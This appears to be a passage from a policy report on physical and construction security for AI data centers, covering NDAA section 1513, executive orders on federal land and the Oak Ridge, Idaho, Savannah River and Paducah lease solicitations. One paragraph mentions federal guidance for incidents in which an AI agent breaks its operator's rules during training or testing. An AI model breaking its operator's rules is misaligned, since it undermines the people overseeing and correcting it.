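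Section 1513 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026 directs the Defense Department to develop a framework of cybersecurity and physical security standards for the AI systems it acquires. The framework has to address insider threats, supply chain risks, tampering and theft. The department can apply it to contractors through its purchasing rules.

This is the most likely route to a binding requirement, because a company that wanted the department's business would have to comply. Microsoft accepted months of accreditation for its Top Secret cloud for much the same reason. A lab that sold nothing to the department would be unaffected.

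The section does not specify how to build a data center or who should inspect one. The department could require good locks and guards at a finished site and ignore its construction, or it could ask contractors for the construction records. Those records would be difficult to provide for a company that rented space in a building someone else had finished years earlier. If the department wants them, it should say so well before it requires them in contracts, so that companies building now can keep them.

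### Developments since September 2026

In October 2026, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*. It lists ten voluntary practices for AI companies to follow when an AI agent breaks its operator's rules during training or testing, including preserving evidence and notifying the government. The guidance covers the behavior of AI systems, so it doesn't fill the gap in reporting physical intrusions that the American Security Project identified.

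The document also shows that CAISI has a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Any later work on the data center framework may appear under that name.

In November, Rajic (2026) argued in *Data Is Physical; Its Security Must Be, Too* that policymakers need to consider protecting the physical infrastructure of data centers as the centers expand. Her article, written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, covers data centers in general and is not a standard.

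A contract can make a voluntary standard binding. An AI company could require its landlord to follow the SL5 draft, or a federal agency could require a standard in a lease for public land. The contract would need to name the version of the standard and the parts of ICD 705 that apply, because the draft leaves open which parts to use and several technical questions.

The table shows how fully each document covers the three parts of classified-facility construction practice. "Not known" means that no public text appears to settle the point.

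| Document | Status | Binding or voluntary | Building specification | Controlled building process | Independent accreditation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL5 draft 0.1 | Preliminary draft, March 2026 | Voluntary | Yes, though the subset of ICD 705 varies | Partly: rules for hardware suppliers, none specifically for builders | No, the company accredits itself |
| AI705 | Presented July 2026 | Voluntary | Probably, judging by its title | Not known | Not known |
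| RAND SL3 standard | Presented July 2026 | Voluntary | Not known | Not known | Not known |
| Foundation for American Innovation gap analysis | Published February 2026 | Advice only | Identifies gaps but sets no specification | No | No |
| AI Action Plan | Policy since July 2025 | Guides agencies, not companies | Calls for standards but sets none | No | No |
| NIST SP 800-239 | Public draft, July 2026 | Voluntary for companies | Outside its scope | Outside its scope | Outside its scope |
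| NIST companion effort | Announced July 2026 | Not known | Planned | Supply chain planned, builders not known | Not known |
| CAISI framework | Presented July 2026 | Not known | Not known | Not known | Not known |
| Section 1513 | Law | Binding on the Defense Department, and on contractors through its contracts | Left to the department | Left to the department | Left to the department |

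## Security requirements for data centers on federal land

The US government owns a great deal of land and can offer it, along with faster permits and help with power, to companies that accept security requirements for their data centers. A land lease is a good place for rules about builders because the two sides normally sign it before construction starts.

### Special compute zones

In 2025, the think tank IFP proposed "special compute zones", where the government would help companies build AI clusters of at least 5 gigawatts. It estimated that a cluster that size would be around 50 times larger than the biggest at the time. The zones could be on federal land where local governments have little control, near nuclear plants or retiring coal plants, or in areas with geothermal energy. The government would speed up permits and help finance new power plants. In return, AI and computing companies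 would commit to investing in security, with help from US intelligence agencies.

IFP treats weak security as a market failure. A company that pays to keep out China's best hackers may fall behind competitors that don't. A stolen model could harm the whole country, but the company would bear only part of the damage, so it has reason to spend less on security than the public would want. Companies badly want electricity, and IFP would make stronger security a condition of getting it sooner.

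Hardening the one-gigawatt example campus would cost about as much as a six-week delay. An owner who agreed to harden it in exchange for federal help would therefore come out ahead financially if that help opened the campus two months sooner and the security work caused no delay of its own.

Building on federal land may not be faster. The law firm Perkins Coie warns in its briefing *Department of Energy Solicits Proposals for AI Data Centers and Co-located Power* that projects there still need environmental and historic preservation reviews, and that old nuclear sites also have cleanup rules. It calls the extent of federal fast-tracking a "critical unanswered question". If the reviews add more time than the government saves, companies have little reason to accept the security terms.

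IFP's main example of an attacker is a Chinese state-backed hacking group, which doesn't need access to a building site. An agreement designed to stop hackers might produce strong network security in a building constructed the ordinary way. To cover construction too, the government would have to ask for a security plan before the company hired its contractor.

Anthropic also proposed in 2025 that AI companies build on land belonging to the Defense and Energy Departments. Both departments already build secure rooms for their own work, so they have officials who could review such a plan.

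### Executive Order 14141

Six days before leaving office, President Biden signed Executive Order 14141, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025). The order directed the Defense and Energy Departments to each find, if possible, at least three sites that companies could lease for frontier AI data centers.

The timetable was short. The departments had until February 28, 2025, to find the sites, until March 31 to ask for proposals, and until June 30 to announce winners. Applicants would have at most 30 days to respond. The leases would set targets to start construction by January 1, 2026, and run at full capacity by the end of 2027.

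#### Lab-security measures

The order defines "lab-security measures" as steps to detect, prevent or mitigate three kinds of threat:

- threats to the operation of a data center
- threats to the integrity of the information and other assets stored there
- unauthorized access to that information or those assets

The definition covers both physical and cyber threats. It is broader than the purpose of ICD 705 because it also covers someone shutting down the machines.

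Applicants had to submit a plan of proposed lab-security measures, including rules on access for people and materials, but the order tied these measures to the "operation" of the site. The order also required technical construction plans, but it didn't require security measures in them. A company could therefore have described the badge checks at its finished data center without explaining who would build it. A careful applicant might have covered construction anyway, because an implant left by a builder would threaten later operation.

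Security measures were one of 16 considerations in choosing the winners. Others included financing, energy efficiency, labor standards and experience with similar construction projects.

#### Duties on tenants

The order was stricter about the leases, which would require tenants to follow technical standards for cyber, supply chain and physical security. These standards would protect the site's facilities, equipment and data, including model weights, and anything used "in the course of work performed on the site". Construction is work on the site, so the standards could have applied to builders.

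The Commerce Department would choose the standards through NIST, after consulting the Defense and Energy Departments and the Director of National Intelligence. The director's office issued ICD 705, so the consultation could have brought SCIF construction rules into the leases. But the order referred NIST to guidelines written under two earlier executive orders, one on cybersecurity and one on AI, and did not name ICD 705.

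The order explicitly mentioned construction in its provisions on investors. Tenants would have to report information about a project's funding, including funding for its construction. They would also have to limit the involvement of anyone whom the Defense or Energy Secretary considered a national security concern. The government could have used this power to keep a particular contractor away from a site. The power would have been less useful against an electrician whom a foreign agency had secretly recruited, because the government would already have had to suspect that person.

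The order's equipment requirements covered servers and chips but not wallboard. The order gave the Defense Department a year to write regulations protecting the computing hardware on its sites, with penalties for violations. The regulations had to include high-impact standards from FedRAMP, the program that approves cloud services for federal agencies. The Energy Department had to impose substantively the same rules where the law allowed. AI developers that owned and operated the data centers would also have to buy a share of their advanced chips from US factories, or plan how to qualify such chips for use.

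Under the three-part test for classified-facility construction, the order could have led to a building specification and some control over builders, depending on the standards NIST chose. It did not provide for independent accreditation, so no official had to approve a Construction Security Plan, inspect the walls or certify the building before it opened. IFP judged the order's security requirements insufficient to protect the most important American AI technology from theft.

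### The replacement order

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14141 in July 2025, about six months before the Defense Department's hardware regulations were due. Its replacement, Executive Order 14318, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*, is mainly about faster reviews and permits.

The new order keeps the policy of offering federal land. It makes leases on military bases subject to security and "force protection" (protecting the people and equipment on the base). It does not set a security standard for the data centers.

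IFP had asked the Trump administration for a new order to fix three faults it saw in Biden's: the order did too little about slow permits and supply shortages, it required clean power, and its security terms were too weak. The new order addressed permits, dropped the clean power requirement, and removed the old security terms without adding stronger ones. The government still offers companies federal land, but each lease now sets what the company must do in return.

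### What the Oak Ridge solicitation asks for

In April 2025 the Department of Energy named 16 of its sites that could host AI data centers and listed "secure locations" among their advantages. In July it chose four: Idaho National Laboratory, the Oak Ridge Reservation in Tennessee, the Savannah River Site in South Carolina, and the Paducah Gaseous Diffusion Plant in Kentucky.

The Department of Energy's *Request for Proposal No. DE-ORR-0037830* (2025) sets the terms for Oak Ridge. It offers about 95 acres next to Oak Ridge National Laboratory (Site Area A) and up to 150 acres at a former uranium enrichment plant (Site Area B). The department wants "rapid development of AI data center capacity to meet commercial market needs".

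The deal is a land lease, so federal purchasing rules don't apply. This also limits the reach of section 1513, which covers only AI systems that the Defense Department acquires. A company that rents land from the Energy Department and sells computing to private customers supplies nothing to the Defense Department.

#### Foreign ownership and influence

The Oak Ridge terms are strictest on foreign ownership. A bidder must be a company organized under US law, with a place of business in the United States and majority domestic ownership and control. A foreign investor could therefore own a minority share, subject to review.

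Bidders also certify that neither they nor any other project participant is an "Entity of Concern". This category includes organizations and people on several US government lists, such as the list of Chinese military companies and the Commerce Department's export blacklist. The Energy Secretary can add others that pose a threat to national security, or a risk of intellectual property theft, that cannot be managed.

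The bidder and each participant must disclose their foreign connections and report relevant changes within 15 business days. The department reviews the project for foreign influence before choosing a winner and throughout the lease. It can require the removal of a person or company, or end the lease if it can't reduce the risk enough, and companies cannot appeal.

These powers are considerable, and they last through construction. They work best against risks that appear in ownership records, contracts or government lists. A spy agency that placed someone with an American subcontractor would try to avoid appearing in any of them.

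#### Construction workers

The solicitation doesn't mention security clearances or the citizenship of construction workers, though the department may add a lease clause requiring the company to report its directors' citizenship. Generally, only US companies and US persons could build a SCIF in Tennessee.

Bidders must submit a plan for finding and training enough workers. The suggested topics include apprenticeships, local hiring and childcare, but not background checks.

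#### The Security Plan

Bidders also write a Security Plan covering cyber, physical, supply chain and other risks. The department expects to refine it with the winner, using "existing standards" that the solicitation does not name. There were few to choose from when bids were due on December 1, 2025. The SL5 draft appeared three months later, and NIST's standards for AI data centers are still unfinished.

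A separate clause makes development and construction "subject to DOE security requirements", which is the department's best opportunity to control the building process. The solicitation doesn't list the requirements, so the department could require US workers, locked storage for materials and an inspection before crews close the walls, or it could ask for much less.

Security carries modest weight in the scoring of bids. The department ranks five factors and gives the most weight to the bidder's finances and what the government receives for the land. The project plan, which includes the Security Plan as one of its 17 items, ties for last with the project description. The bidder's willingness to meet the site's security requirements counts separately, under a middle-ranked factor.

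The scoring therefore gives bidders little reason to offer more security than their competitors. Strict controls on builders could even hurt a bidder's chances if they cost so much that it has to offer lower rent. The department can still reject a proposal that presents an unacceptable risk, so security may work mainly as a minimum requirement.

#### Equipment

Bidders must explain which resources and materials will come from abroad, and the department may favor projects that use American suppliers. Another of the possible lease clauses requires advance notice of certain changes to the equipment, including the use of:

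- drone parts from a "foreign country of concern"
- equipment with source code written in such a country
- equipment from such a country that connects to the internet or another remote system

The clause also covers any company or other entity from such a country that will have physical or remote access to the equipment after delivery. This could include a firm that installs cooling pumps or updates their software, so the clause applies to part of the construction work.

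The clause requires notice but does not ban the equipment. After receiving notice, the department can ask for protective measures or end the lease. The clause would probably cover a Chinese-made transformer of the kind xAI's affiliate imported for Colossus if it had remote monitoring. It might not cover a simpler transformer with no software or network connection.

#### Access to the site

Neither part of the Oak Ridge site is inside a guarded perimeter. The solicitation lists "no site-specific security protocols or access restrictions" for each. Site Area A is outside the laboratory's fence, and a state highway runs through it. Some land to the west, including patrol roads, is off limits to protect the government's property rather than the data center's. Tenants at Site Area B would share roads with neighboring businesses.

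Part of Site Area B also belongs to a national historical park that commemorates the Manhattan Project. A museum and a viewing platform next to it receive visitors every day. The department presumes that any data center on the old plant's footprint would have to show visitors how large the plant was and "be constructed to draw attention", which SCIF designers usually try to avoid. The Oak Ridge location would not be secret, but this need not make the data halls insecure, since Epoch's analysts can find large data centers from satellite images anyway.

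The department can require the tenant to put up an approved type of fence. Its staff can enter the property at reasonable times, and at any time in an emergency. An official could use this right to inspect unfinished walls, although the solicitation doesn't require it. Entering a finished hall might conflict with the SL5 draft's vetting and escort rules.

The public can request copies of proposals under the Freedom of Information Act. The department can withhold some confidential material, but it advises bidders to leave out critically sensitive proprietary details. A bidder would do better to describe its wall design in general terms and submit the drawings later through a protected system.

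#### Rules for the laboratory and rules for the data center

Some of these terms protect the government's site from the data center and its builders. Others protect the data center itself.

| Term at Oak Ridge | What it mainly protects | How far it covers construction |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on structures and activities that harm site security | The government's site | Fully, but only for effects on the site |
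| Limits on nearby patrol roads and controlled areas | The government's site | Keeps crews out of those areas |
| Approved fence | Both | If the department wants it before work starts |
| Foreign ownership and influence reviews | Both | Companies and known individuals, not the whole crew |
| Security Plan | The data center, adjusted to the site's needs | Depends on negotiation |
| Notice of foreign equipment | The data center | Equipment and some installers |

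The difference matters most when an uncleared worker is in an unfinished data hall. Because the hall is outside the laboratory's fence, the worker may pose little danger to government secrets, and the laboratory's guards may have no reason to intervene. But the worker could leave something behind the wallboard that threatens the AI company years later.

### Idaho, Savannah River and Paducah

Idaho National Laboratory was the first of the four sites to seek bids, in September 2025, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Seeks Proposals for AI Data Centers, Energy Projects* (2025). Hogan Lovells' *DOE opens the door to AI data centers and energy projects*, a law firm briefing, reports that companies could bid for land within an area of about 100,000 acres. The laboratory's whole site covers 890 square miles, or about 570,000 acres.

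A data center on federal land could be far from any neighbor, which fits Harris and Harris's advice to build on undeveloped land away from cities. Remoteness makes strangers easier to notice, but it doesn't help guard against a construction worker who has permission to be on site.

The Energy Department will not give Idaho tenants access to its internal power network, its water rights or a fiber connection. Keeping the data center's utilities separate from the laboratory's may help both sides, but it also requires the tenant to bring in more outside suppliers. A short Hogan Lovells briefing lists electricity, water and networking among the main challenges for bidders and does not mention worker vetting or secure construction. This omission is weak evidence about the final terms, because a short briefing can easily leave out security clauses.

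Holland & Knight (2025) told clients that tenants at Idaho would pay to design, build, operate and decommission their projects. The department expected to announce its selections by December 19, 2025. What has happened since then at Idaho or Oak Ridge is less clear.

Plans for Savannah River are further along. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons, sought bids there. On July 20, 2026, NNSA (2026) announced that it had chosen Amentum, an engineering and government services contractor, to negotiate a phased lease. The project would include a one-gigawatt data center and about two gigawatts of on-site power, first from natural gas and later from nuclear energy.

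NNSA stressed that this was not a final award. The project still has to pass safety and security evaluations and obtain permits. The evaluations could involve close scrutiny of the builders or cover only the risk to the nuclear site next door. NNSA did not specify which in its announcement.

At Paducah, the Department of Energy offered about 785 acres of a reservation where the government enriched uranium until 2013. On July 29, 2026, it announced a partnership that it expects to create about 8,000 construction jobs and 600 permanent ones (*Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access*, 2026). The planned campus would cost $100 billion, according to Tamborrino's *$100B data center campus coming to DOE land in Kentucky* (2026).

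The crew at Paducah could be larger than the one at Abilene, where Crusoe thanked 7,000 workers. If the government wanted only US persons on the site, it would need to tell the builder before hiring began. Checking thousands of workers after they had started would be slower, and some might already have finished their work and left.

The program has not been fast by the standards of private developers. The department took more than 15 months from its first request for information to choose Amentum, which still had no lease. Crusoe took about 16 months from clearing land at Abilene to opening the first building. The comparison is somewhat unfair because it leaves out the time Crusoe needed to find land and partners, but it supports Perkins Coie's doubts about how much time federal land saves.

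The department's schedule for Oak Ridge allows 6 to 18 months for development, then one to two years for construction. Officials could review a Construction Security Plan during development without delaying the opening, as long as they asked for it early.

### Data centers on military bases

The Air Force and the Army have also sought developers for data centers on their bases. Many bases have guarded gates and identity checks for visitors, which Oak Ridge doesn't offer. If the data center is inside the gates, the construction crew has to pass those checks every day.

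Guards at the gate would make a building site more secure than an open one, but they are only one part of a controlled building process. To avoid delays at the gate, a developer might build on land at the edge of a base with its own entrance, where the crew would pass fewer checks.

The military has its own reasons to control a data center project on a base, because a tall building or a crew with cameras could expose what happens there. The "force protection" condition in Executive Order 14318 addresses such risks. A commander could be satisfied that the data center did not endanger the base even if its data halls were easy to bug.

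If the Defense Department plans to use the computers itself, it could go further by applying its section 1513 standards through the purchase contract or by sponsoring a SCIF for classified work. For a purely commercial data center, the lease would have to contain the construction rules.

### Whether federal land has meant classified-grade construction

So far, building on federal land has not by itself committed a company to classified-grade construction. The Oak Ridge solicitation comes closest to requiring a controlled building process, because it subjects companies to screening for foreign influence and construction to the Department of Energy's security requirements. It does not specify the walls, doors or shielding of the data halls, mention ICD 705, or require independent accreditation.

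| Site | Land offered | Main known terms | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho | About 100,000 acres | Tenant finds its own power, water and fiber | Selections expected in December 2025 |
| Oak Ridge | About 245 acres | US majority ownership, foreign-influence reviews, Security Plan | Bids due December 1, 2025 |
| Savannah River | 250 to 450 acres of a larger area | Phased lease, subject to security evaluations | Amentum chosen to negotiate, July 2026 |
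| Paducah | About 785 acres | Land leased as it stands | Partnership announced, July 2026 |

The final leases could be stricter than the solicitations. At Savannah River, NNSA was still negotiating in July 2026, so it had time to ask for a Construction Security Plan and an independent inspector.

The Energy Department also has an advantage over a private landlord as an accreditor because it employs people who know how to protect secret work and doesn't depend on the tenant for its income. But it would not be completely independent, because it wants the data centers to open quickly and would receive rent from them. It might avoid some of this conflict of interest by giving the accreditation decision to security officials who had no part in negotiating the lease.

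Oak Ridge National Laboratory's need for secure computing may be another reason for accreditation. The solicitation asks how a project could support that need from as early as October 2028. If the laboratory used the data center for classified work, the government could sponsor a SCIF in part of the building, though this would protect only the models that ran inside it.

A federal lease could also solve a problem that Abilene's developers faced when the expected tenant changed. At Oak Ridge, a company needs the department's written approval to transfer its lease or sublet the property, so the department could refuse any new tenant that would not accept the existing security terms.
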